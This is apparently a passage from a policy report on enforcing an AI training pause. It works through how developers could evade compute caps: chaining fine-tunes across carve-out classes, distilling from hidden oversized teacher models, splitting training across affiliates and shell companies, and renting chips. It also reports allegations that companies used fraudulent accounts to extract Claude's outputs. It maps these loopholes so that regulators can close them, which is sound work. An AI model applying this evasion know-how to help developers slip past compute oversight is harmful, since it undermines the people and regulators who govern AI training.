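|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, each run alone | 10^23 | Never |
| MIRI draft, if it added post-training runs | 10^23 | Run 2 |
| 15 percent, in the aggregate | 6 × 10^23 | Run 7 |
| One third, fixed baseline, changes added | 1.3 × 10^24 | Run 15 |
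| SB 1047 | None, because the base is below 10^26 | Never |

Only the MIRI draft would ban training that crosses its line. The other rules would determine who has to document, test or report the model.

### Combining classes

The carve-outs in the MIRI draft give developers another way to accumulate training. Separate carve-outs could cover medical models, safety work and coding assistants, each with its own conditions. But the weights from a medical run are an ordinary file, so a developer can use them as the starting point for a coding run.

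Suppose the technical body allows a company to train a medical model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the Strict Threshold, under oversight. The company includes a lot of general text in the training data, which is reasonable because a medical model has to understand ordinary language. It then does a safety run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP to make the model refuse harmful requests, and a coding run of the same size so that hospitals can use the model to maintain their software. Each step has a believable purpose and fits its class. The company ends up with a general model trained with 3.18 × 10^24 FLOP, which it could not legally have trained as a general model. It could also train the specialist models separately and merge their weights, though merging loses some performance.

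The danger depends on how well training in one field carries over to others. There is little direct evidence about that, though Composer 2 offers a hint. Cursor trained it only for software work, but it gained 14 points on Terminal-Bench, where Cursor notes that many tasks are abstract puzzles, such as computing chess moves. These puzzles still involve writing and running code, so the result doesn't show that a coding run would improve medical reasoning. But coding skill alone may be enough of a worry for a pause, because automated AI research depends on it.

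Safety evaluations are also an awkward class, because some of them produce a more dangerous set of weights. To find out whether someone could turn a model into a weapon, evaluators sometimes fine-tune it on the dangerous task and measure how good it gets. A carve-out for evaluations would need to require the developer to delete the fine-tuned weights afterward, or at least forbid further training from them.

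Inspectors can't always sort runs by purpose either. When Cursor trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning, it rewarded correct code, clear communication and careful use of tools in the same run. A company could truthfully describe a similar run as capability training or as training to improve the model's behavior. Under a presumption of approval, it would have an incentive to choose the description that gets the easier review.

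Article VIII of the MIRI draft permits research on specific applications only if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", but Article IV(4) sets no such condition for training. Adding it would give inspectors a reason to reject the general text in the medical run, or to require tests of unrelated abilities before and after the run. But the condition might also rule out useful medical models, if they depend on general language ability. The draft could instead allow the run but restrict its weights to the approved use, so that any later training outside the class counts as a new application to train the whole model.

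A regulator could also ignore the labels and count every run behind the final weights. Pistillo and Villalobos oppose counting all fine-tuning, partly because safety training would then use up some of a developer's allowance and some developers would do less of it. By their figures, most fine-tuning takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. As a compromise, a rule could exempt 1 percent in total, measured from a fixed baseline, and count everything beyond that regardless of purpose. For the model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the exemption would be 4 × 10^22 FLOP, so even one of the twenty runs would exceed it. UL2R shows that a developer can sometimes gain a lot from 1 percent, but a developer who used the exemption that way would have none left for safety training.

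## Distillation from larger models and the de minimis rule

A rule that counts every run behind a model's weights can still miss the computation behind its training data. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of another model, the teacher. The student can start from random parameters, so its weights need not descend from the teacher's. A regulator who traces the student's weights will then find only the student's own runs, however much computation the teacher took.

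### Three ways to distill

In the simplest method, the developer sends questions to the teacher, collects its text answers and trains the student to predict them token by token. An ordinary customer has enough access to do this. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did it in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what the MIRI draft allows without a report.

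A developer can also train the student on the teacher's output probabilities. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 7 percent and Melbourne 2 percent. The text alone would teach the student only that Canberra came next, but the probabilities also show which wrong answers are nearly right. For each token, the student tries to minimize:

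loss = −Σ p_teacher(a) × log p_student(a)

The sum covers every token *a* in the vocabulary, and it is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Companies that sell access to a closed model rarely reveal all its probabilities, so this method mostly suits developers who have the teacher's weights.

With either method, the student learns from text it did not write. If it makes a mistake early in a long proof, it must continue from a point that the teacher's tidy answers never covered. The third method deals with this by having the student make its own attempts. The teacher then gives its probabilities for each token the student wrote, or grades the whole attempt. Grading turns the process into reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge. An inspector who searched the training data would find little or no text by the teacher, because the student wrote the attempts.

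### What the student's FLOP count omits

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, divide the computation for distillation on output probabilities into three parts. They use a more exact formula because their models are small, but with the usual rules of thumb it becomes:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher. D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from, and D_T the number the teacher learned from. Suppose a developer trains a student with 8 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using a teacher with 200 billion parameters that somebody trained on 4 trillion:

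| Part of the work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^11) | 9.6 × 10^21 |
| Running the teacher | 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^11) | 8 × 10^22 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) | 4.8 × 10^24 |

The student's training takes 0.2 percent of the total computation and fits in the MIRI draft's free tier. Running the teacher takes eight times as much, but it isn't training under the draft's definition because it doesn't adjust any parameters.

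The EU's AI Act covers a little more. Pistillo and Villalobos quote a recital that includes "synthetic data generation" in a model's cumulative computation. That would probably cover the computation a teacher model uses to write training text, but not the far larger amount used to train the teacher.

It is sometimes reasonable to leave the teacher's training out of a student's count. A popular open model may have thousands of students, and counting all of its training toward each one would make hobby projects look like frontier models. Whether to count a weighted part of the teacher's training is a question for aggregation rules.

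### How much distillation saves

Busbridge and colleagues trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, varying the teachers and students separately. They found that a student's loss depends on its own size, the number of tokens it learns from and the teacher's loss. A large teacher and a smaller one that trained for longer are equally useful if they have the same loss. Their formula predicted students' losses to within about 1 percent.

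When Busbridge and colleagues included the compute used to train the teacher, distillation always produced a worse student than ordinary training with the same total compute. If the teacher already existed, distillation was better until the compute budget reached a certain size, larger for bigger students, at which ordinary training caught up. Distillation therefore helps most when a good teacher already exists and the student is trained with little compute. A pause would create those conditions, since strong models would still exist and legal training runs would be small.

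These results cover pre-training on ordinary English web text. They don't show how well a student learns reasoning or programming from a teacher's worked solutions, the main subject of the 2026 distillation disputes.

Distillation also has a limit called the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for the student to imitate, and eventually a better teacher produces a worse student. Chen Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), looked for a rule that would give the best teacher size for any student size. Busbridge and colleagues found that size only partly explains the gap, which depends on how well each model can learn, including how much data it has seen. The teacher in the example has 25 times as many parameters as its student and may be too strong for it. A developer whose student has to stay under a cap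 therefore can't keep improving it just by finding a bigger teacher.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that distillation and related techniques let a developer reach a teacher's capability with up to ten times less computation. They relied on these examples:

| Student | Teacher | What the developers reported |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | BERT | 40 percent smaller |
| TinyBERT | BERT | 7.5 times smaller |
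| Orca (13 billion parameters) | GPT-4 and ChatGPT | About a tenth of ChatGPT's computation |
| MiniMA | LLaMA2-7B | 50 times less computation |

The first two figures compare model sizes and the last two compare computation. None of them shows that the student was as capable as its teacher. The 50-fold figure for MiniMA may also be misleading. In their pilot experiments, Zhang and colleagues made each student by pruning the teacher, which means deleting some of its parameters. If they made MiniMA this way, it inherited much of LLaMA's training, which the comparison leaves out.

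Pistillo and Villalobos also reproduce an experiment in which the best distilled models needed 60 percent less computation than equally capable models trained without a teacher, a 2.5-fold saving. The tenfold figure is therefore best treated as an early, rough upper estimate. All these student models date from 2023 or earlier, and newer examples are hard to add because companies such as OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their closed models, so nobody outside OpenAI can calculate, for example, how much smaller Qwen2.5-72B is than o1.

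### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Some students in the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues had a lower loss than their teachers. This is less surprising given that some students were larger than their teachers. A developer can also discard the teacher's wrong answers, so the student learns from better answers than the teacher usually produces. A student with several teachers can combine their strengths and become better overall than any of them, even if it doesn't beat the best teacher at any one skill.

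Problems that none of its teachers can solve are harder for a student. Imitating the teachers gives it no information about the answers, so it needs another source, such as a program that checks its work. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research on "reincarnated" agents, which learn from an earlier agent and then continue with reinforcement learning. Matching the earlier agent took 10 to 15 times less computation than starting from scratch, but surpassing it took only 2 to 5 times less. If language models behave similarly, a teacher saves proportionally less computation when the student must surpass it.

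### Which kinds of distillation advance the frontier

Copying a model that predates the pause doesn't advance the frontier, because the capability already exists. It can still cause harm by giving that capability to developers who lacked it and by making it cheaper to run. Anthropic argues that copies are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

Distilling an old model into a new one could also get around the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. A student that starts from random parameters after the agreement is a new model, so its limit is 10^24 FLOP instead of the 10^23 FLOP allowed for post-training an old model. A developer could transfer part of an old model's ability to a new student and train it with up to ten times as much computation. Above 10^22 FLOP, the inspectors would see the training data and could object, but not on the grounds that the training exceeded a limit.

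A developer could also distill from an illegal teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains an "incognito" model above the threshold, never releases it and distills it into a smaller model that it can sell. Training the teacher advances the frontier and directly breaks the cap, while the distillation only helps the developer profit from it. According to Busbridge and colleagues' results, training a teacher just to make one student wastes computation, so a developer would do this only if it needed a product that looked legal or also wanted to use the teacher in secret. Pistillo and Villalobos think the tactic's success depends heavily on whether regulators check for models that a company uses only internally.

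Alternating distillation with reinforcement learning is the only one of the three that could advance the frontier through permitted runs alone. Suppose a developer trains a student from scratch with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, improves it with another 9 × 10^21 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and uses its best answers to train the next student. Each run is in the free tier. After five rounds the developer has used 9 × 10^22 FLOP, but the final weights descend only from the last two runs, which total 1.8 × 10^22. The reinforcement learning can add abilities that no earlier model had, because it can reward programs for passing tests, and whether a program passes doesn't depend on the teacher's abilities.

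This would be an inefficient way to train. The developer has to train a new student in every round, and each student probably loses some of what its teacher learned. Continuing with the same weights, as in the chains of fine-tunes, would usually be better unless the developer wanted a smaller model or wanted to hide the earlier runs. Busbridge and colleagues tested single distillations, so their formula does not show how much would remain after five rounds.

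### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Anthropic made a much more detailed accusation on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

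| Developer | Exchanges alleged | What they were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

All three methods of distillation need output from the teacher, and the accounts reportedly collected several kinds. Anthropic said DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which produces training text for a reasoning model. It said DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric for use in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

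Anthropic said it had used internet addresses, payment patterns and other data to trace the accounts, in some cases to named researchers. It did not publish that data. It competes with the companies it accused, and it supports the export controls that it argued the campaigns were undermining.

The U.S. government made similar accusations on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. Moonshot, for example, had allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

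In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The mistake is a reason not to treat the list as a precise record of which teacher trained which student, but it doesn't disprove the wider accusation.

Chinese officials rejected the charge. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reported that a spokesperson for the embassy in Washington called the American "hyping" of distillation an attack on China's progress. According to ITPro, China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". Chinese regulators had been more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July. A U.S. official told Reuters that they defended distillation as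 a standard technique but were open to acting against intellectual property theft, without committing to anything specific.

The American response has so far consisted mainly of warnings and advice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation in November, the department referred to earlier statements such as his. The security agencies advised American companies to verify customers' identities and watch for accounts that run around the clock. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that companies can secretly give suspected distillers vaguer reasoning or switch them to a weaker model. Amodei's September essay on pacing AI development also called for a crackdown on distillation.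 An opinion piece in The Brussels Times interpreted that call as part of an effort to keep the American lead during a slowdown.

Nobody has shown how much the student models gained from distillation. A U.S. official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and also credited better engineering, algorithms and data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the agencies measured how much distillation contributed to China's progress.

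Some evidence suggests that distillation can't replace computing power. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has an interest in complaining about chip controls, but Anthropic, which supports them, also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. This suggests that limiting the student model's computation during a pause would still restrict what distillation can achieve, even if a FLOP count underestimates the student's capabilities.

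### The clause New York removed

New York came close to regulating distilled models directly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Like California's SB 53, it imposes duties on frontier developers but doesn't require them to get permission to train.

As the National Law Review explains, the original text defined a frontier model in two ways. The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered any model that was made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" and cost more than $5 million in compute. JD Supra summarizes the definition of distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. At MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, $5 million pays for around 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A distilled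 model could therefore have come under the law with about a twentieth of the computation required for other models.

New York's amended law, which Governor Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, has no distillation clause. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that a frontier model is now a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

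The final wording covers a long chain of fine-tunes better than it covers a distilled model. If a developer fine-tunes a model on a teacher's answers, that fine-tuning counts, but the teacher's computation doesn't. A student trained from scratch is not a modification of its teacher, so only its own training counts. The old clause would have included more students, but it applied only if the teacher was a frontier model, and its $5 million condition exempted cheap students, the ones distillation makes most useful.

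### The de minimis rule in export control

The old RAISE clause treated a product as regulated because of what went into it. American export law has long done this for foreign goods with American parts. Under section 734.4 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a foreign-made product escapes U.S. export rules if its share of controlled American content is small enough. (The customs exemption for small parcels has the same name but depends on a parcel's value.)

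For most destinations, a product is exempt if its share of controlled American content is 25 percent or less. For countries under the strictest controls, such as Iran and North Korea, the limit is 10 percent. Some sensitive goods have no minimum, so any controlled American content brings them under the rules. These include certain encryption technology and goods with American military parts bound for countries under a U.S. arms embargo, including China.

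The calculation is:

share = value of controlled American content ÷ value of the finished product

Only content that would need a license for the destination counts as controlled. Suppose a German company sells a machine for $200,000 that contains $60,000 worth of American parts, of which $44,000 worth would need a license to go to the buyer's country. The controlled share is 22 percent, so the company can ship the machine to most countries without an American license. It would need one for a country with the 10 percent limit. The share might also be higher there, because more of the parts would probably be controlled. If all of them were, it would be 30 percent.

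Splitting the product doesn't help the exporter, because half the machine with half the American parts still has an American share of 22 percent. But the exporter can dilute the share by putting the same parts into a more valuable product. In a machine worth $500,000, the $44,000 of American parts would make up 8.8 percent of the value.

The share test also doesn't cover products that contain no American parts but depend on American know-how. For example, Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. For such cases, the government uses the foreign direct product rule. Whatever the share of American parts, the rule covers certain foreign-made goods if a manufacturer produced them directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on equipment made with that technology or software.

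The rule has several versions, and which one applies can matter a great deal. In late 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a company it suspected of diverting AI chips to China, on the Entity List, which restricts what foreign companies can buy. Chris McGuire, a former export-control official, noticed that the listing lacked "Footnote 4", a label that extends the restrictions to many foreign-made goods, so he thought it would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to chips from Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* counters that a separate direct product rule already covers advanced AI chips worldwide.

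The government had a rule of this kind for AI models on the books for almost two years. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of the most advanced models and included a foreign direct product rule for weights produced abroad. Holland & Knight notes that the November 2026 rule removed both.

### What a share of a teacher could mean

A regulator could use either approach for distilled models. One of Pistillo and Villalobos' proposals resembles the zero level, because it would regulate every student whose teacher was above the threshold, however small the student. This rule is easy to state but could cover far too many models. The web now contains a lot of AI-written text, so nearly any new model learns something from a teacher above the threshold, often without its developer knowing. The regulator would have to limit the rule to outputs that a developer collected on purpose,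 or let developers ignore small shares of teacher output.

For a machine, the share is a ratio of prices, but a model has no separately priced parts, and other ways of measuring the share give very different answers. Suppose the student with 8 billion parameters again learns from 200 billion tokens, but the teacher wrote only 1 billion of them and the rest are ordinary text. Training the student still takes 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Writing the answers takes the teacher about 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^9, or 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Suppose also that the student solves 54 percent of a set of programming problems and would have solved 30 percent without the teacher's answers.

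| Meaning of "share" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 billion of 200 billion | 0.5% |
| Computation, counting only the teacher's writing | 4 × 10^20 of 10^22 | 4% |
| Computation, including the teacher's training | 4.8 × 10^24 of 4.81 × 10^24 | 99.8% |
| Capability | 24 of 54 percentage points | 44% |

With a limit of 10 or 25 percent, the same student would be exempt under two of these measures and regulated under the other two.

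Token counts are the easiest measure to check, at least for runs whose data inspectors can see, but they are the least informative measure of the teacher's influence. A billion tokens of worked solutions may teach a student more about programming than 100 billion tokens of web pages. The 3.4 million exchanges alleged in the accusations against Moonshot, for example, would total 6.8 billion tokens if they averaged 2,000 each, or 0.04 percent of the 15.5 trillion tokens in Kimi K2's pre-training. A developer can also dilute the teacher's share by adding cheap text, much as an exporter can put controlled parts into a more expensive machine. If the teacher only grades the student's attempts, its share of the training text is zero.

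Computation is a better match for a cap that already counts FLOP, but the result depends almost entirely on whether the teacher's training is included. If it is left out, a strong teacher that writes a few excellent answers adds very little to the count. Including it puts almost any student of a large model over the limit, so the test works like the zero level. If the teacher is closed, the student's developer also can't know how much computation went into it.

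The regulator cares about capability, but measuring the teacher's share of it requires training a second student without the teacher's answers, which could take as much computation as the first run. The share would also vary from test to test. In the example it is 44 percent for programming, but it could be close to zero for translation, so the regulator would have to decide in advance which skills matter.

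Of the two rules in export law, the direct product rule fits distillation better. A regulator could ask whether a developer deliberately trained a student on the outputs of a model above the threshold, and then apply stricter conditions to that student, such as a lower FLOP limit. Developers could answer that question before training starts, which a pre-authorized class requires. To spare small projects, the rule could exempt a fixed number of teacher tokens for each student. If the exemption were a percentage instead, developers could raise their allowance by adding ordinary text. The exemption would also have to account for grading, since a teacher may generate very few tokens when it grades.

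## Affiliates, shell companies and other jurisdictions

A regulator can add up all of a company's training runs so that the company can't stay under a limit by splitting its training. But if each company has its own total, a developer can divide the work among several companies.

Suppose a pause gives each developer an allowance of 10^23 FLOP a year without review. A developer that sets up seven subsidiaries has eight allowances, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The subsidiaries wouldn't need their own chips, because they could take turns in the parent's data center. 1,000 H100s running there at full rated speed would use up all eight allowances in a little over nine days. If three countries each kept a separate count, the same eight companies would have 24 allowances.

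Each affiliate's extra allowance helps a developer only if the work accumulates, usually because each company passes its checkpoint to the next. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits training per run rather than per developer, so a developer can start another run without creating another company. Affiliates become useful once a regulator applies limits per developer. They could also matter for the draft's ban on breaking up chip clusters, because eight companies with sixteen H100s each might be separate small users or might all belong to one owner with 128 chips.

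### Declared subsidiaries

Declared subsidiaries are the easiest affiliates for a regulator to handle, because the parent lists them in its accounts. The regulator can count the whole group as one developer. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, gave small chip buyers one allowance per ultimate parent. But the rule has to be written to cover the whole group, and for years much of American export law was not written that way.

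Until September 2025, a listing on the Commerce Department's Entity List covered only the named organization and its branches. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) calls this the "legally distinct" standard. A subsidiary with its own legal identity could keep buying. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that some companies formed affiliates to trade without using the listed name.

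The controls on AI chips are stricter because they apply to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. But they restrict exports, so they don't cover a chip that stays in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

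BIS's rule of November 2026 closes only part of this route. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a license, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports. As WilmerHale describes this exclusion, an American company with a Chinese parent seems to qualify, though the older controls on companies with Chinese parents would still apply.

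### The 50 percent rule

On 29 September 2025, BIS tried to deal with unlisted subsidiaries through its Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that BIS modeled the ownership test on one the Treasury's sanctions office had long used.

The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies, so it covers a laboratory if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent. It also follows chains of ownership, with some odd results. If a listed company owns half of a holding company that owns half of a laboratory, the rule covers the holding company and therefore the laboratory, although the listed company's economic interest in the laboratory is only 25 percent. If the listed company instead owned 49 percent of the holding company, and the holding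 company owned the whole laboratory, the rule would cover neither, although the listed company's interest in the laboratory would be 49 percent.

The rule also doesn't cover a company if a listed party appoints most of its board but owns less than half of it. Nor does it cover any American company, whoever owns it, so it would not apply to the kind of company that CBS News investigated, though such a company must still follow the export rules itself.

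Applying the test takes exporters a lot of work. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a foreign buyer, but can't find out how much, must settle the question, obtain a license or find an exception that applies. Foley Hoag thinks exporters can't comply without tracing a buyer's ownership to its ultimate owners.

The rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, the date to which the two countries had extended their trade truce. As of December 2026 the rule is not in force, but it will return in January unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the rule has not been repealed and that BIS has not announced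 whether it will change it.

Six weeks is too short to tell whether the test works, but the suspension shows that a government can trade away an attribution rule for something unrelated. A pause led by the United States and China would face the same risk unless the treaty itself defined which companies count as one.

### Companies under hidden control

A shell company has little or no business of its own. Shell companies can be legal, but smugglers use them to conceal who is buying or paying for goods. Several prosecutions since 2025 concern AI chips.

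Alan Hao Hsu founded Hao Global, a company in Sugar Land, Texas, in 2014. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend Man Pleads Guilty to Smuggling AI Chips to China* reports that the company was inactive until October 2024, when Hsu began ordering Nvidia chips through it from a vacant office suite. By May 2025 he had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth from a supplier in North Carolina, and had paid $53 million. The total was more than 7,000 H100s and H200s, according to court documents obtained by CyberScoop. Chinese companies sent Hsu business leads, and some of the money came through shell companies, though he was supposedly going to resell the chips to American customers.

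Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The 7,000 chips include attempted exports, so fewer may have reached China. Together, all 7,000 could have performed 10^24 FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for a new model, in about 40 hours at full rated speed.

In a much larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, a sales manager and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, with conspiring to divert servers they value at about $2.5 billion to China. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun has since pleaded guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to the indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to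 inspect the real ones, which were already in China. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines are the right ones and that they work, as well as count them.

The most recent of these cases is still an accusation. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced the arrest on 1 October of the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles. Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* names him as Greg Lui and the company as Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors allege that he and others sent servers to Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024 under the names of permitted buyers, then shipped them on to China.

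Smaller cases follow a similar pattern. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes charges against four people who allegedly exported at least 50 H200s, along with H100s and supercomputers, through a front company, Janford Realtor. Money reached the sellers by wire transfer from China.

News reports on these prosecutions focus more on how the defendants moved the goods than on what first made investigators suspicious. The inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is better documented, though nobody has charged the company with a crime and it has denied wrongdoing. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that Megaspeed began as a spinoff from a Chinese gaming company, and that American officials have investigated who owns it and whether it smuggled chips. One of Megaspeed's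 executives took a controlling stake in 2023, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and visited the site with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The department did not add the company to the Entity List until November 2026, seventeen months later. It also listed Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, by name. With the Affiliates Rule suspended, listing Megaspeed alone would not have covered the subsidiary.

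Ownership records are of little use when the owner has put them in someone else's name. In these cases the useful evidence came from orders, payments, suppliers' records and visits. An inspector enforcing a pause could use the same kinds of evidence to link hidden affiliates that buy chips. If the affiliates only rent computing time and pass on a checkpoint, there are no shipments to trace, so the inspector would depend much more on the cloud provider's identity checks.

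### Contractors, joint ventures and rented chips

A developer can also pay an independent company to do a training run. The contractor may have its own owners and staff, as well as other clients, and neither side needs to hide the contract. A rule that counts by corporate group would give the contractor's run a separate allowance, even if the client ends up with the weights.

The November 2026 export rule handles this problem better because it also considers who benefits. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply when a data center serves an unrestricted customer that trains, helps train or merely provides a model for a Chinese company. Under a pause, a regulator could similarly count a contractor's run toward the allowance of whoever ordered it.

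Two developers could gain a third allowance by forming a joint venture in which no owner has a majority. If each developer owns 40 percent and a fund owns the remaining 20 percent, a simple majority test would treat the venture as a separate developer. If the venture then trains a model with 6 × 10^22 FLOP, it would be more accurate to count the full amount against every owner that receives the weights, because each developer can take a complete copy of the model. Dividing the computation by ownership would count only 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP against each developer.

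A developer can rent chips to do a run on someone else's hardware without a contractor. Chinese companies seemed free to do this abroad because BIS had advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that such rentals were not exports, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) advised against a blanket ban, arguing that a provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas an exported chip is hard to recall, and that a ban would move demand to countries with weaker rules.

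BIS now says that some of this renting was already illegal. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that an October 2023 rule controlled chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China, without stating whether that included renting. BIS interprets the rule as covering renting when the Chinese company was the main user. According to WilmerHale, the test is whether the company used more than half of a data center's total computing power, and BIS wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many providers may have relied on the older opinions in good faith. A senator's letter in November cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, but renting chips does not by itself prove a violation.

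A majority-user test is easy to avoid by splitting use between two customers. If two Chinese companies each rent 40 percent of a data center, neither is the majority user. The new limit of 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s, is an absolute amount, so it applies to a large customer whatever its share of the data center. But two smaller customers could each rent 700 H100s, or about 11 million TPP, and stay below the limit individually while renting 22 million together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether a data center must add these amounts together. If the data center doesn't have to, a company could get a second allowance through an affiliate.

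BIS anticipated some of this. Suppliers must now find out whether a data center checks its customers for direct or indirect "ownership or control" from the restricted countries. BIS, quoted in the National Law Review, says this should stop companies from avoiding the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If a data center won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale. Existing data centers that sell a significant amount of computing power to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a license. The rule does not cover data centers in the United States.

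### Tests for treating companies as one

A pause can't simply copy the 50 percent rule, because that rule only extends restrictions from companies BIS has listed to their subsidiaries. A training cap applies to everyone, so the regulator must be able to decide whether any two developers count as one. It could look at ownership, control, shared staff and code, or the model weights.

Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each have an allowance of 10^22 FLOP. The same investor owns 30 percent of each company and holds one of the five seats on each board, and different founders own the rest. Alder trains a model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Birch trains it further with the same amount, and then Cedar does too. The final model took 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train, but no company has exceeded its allowance, and the three have no parent company.

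| Test | Evidence needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority ownership | Share registers | Three developers |
| Control | Votes, board seats, contracts | Probably three developers |
| Shared staff or code | Employment records, code history | Depends on how much they share |
| Same weights | Checkpoints, training records | One model of 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP |

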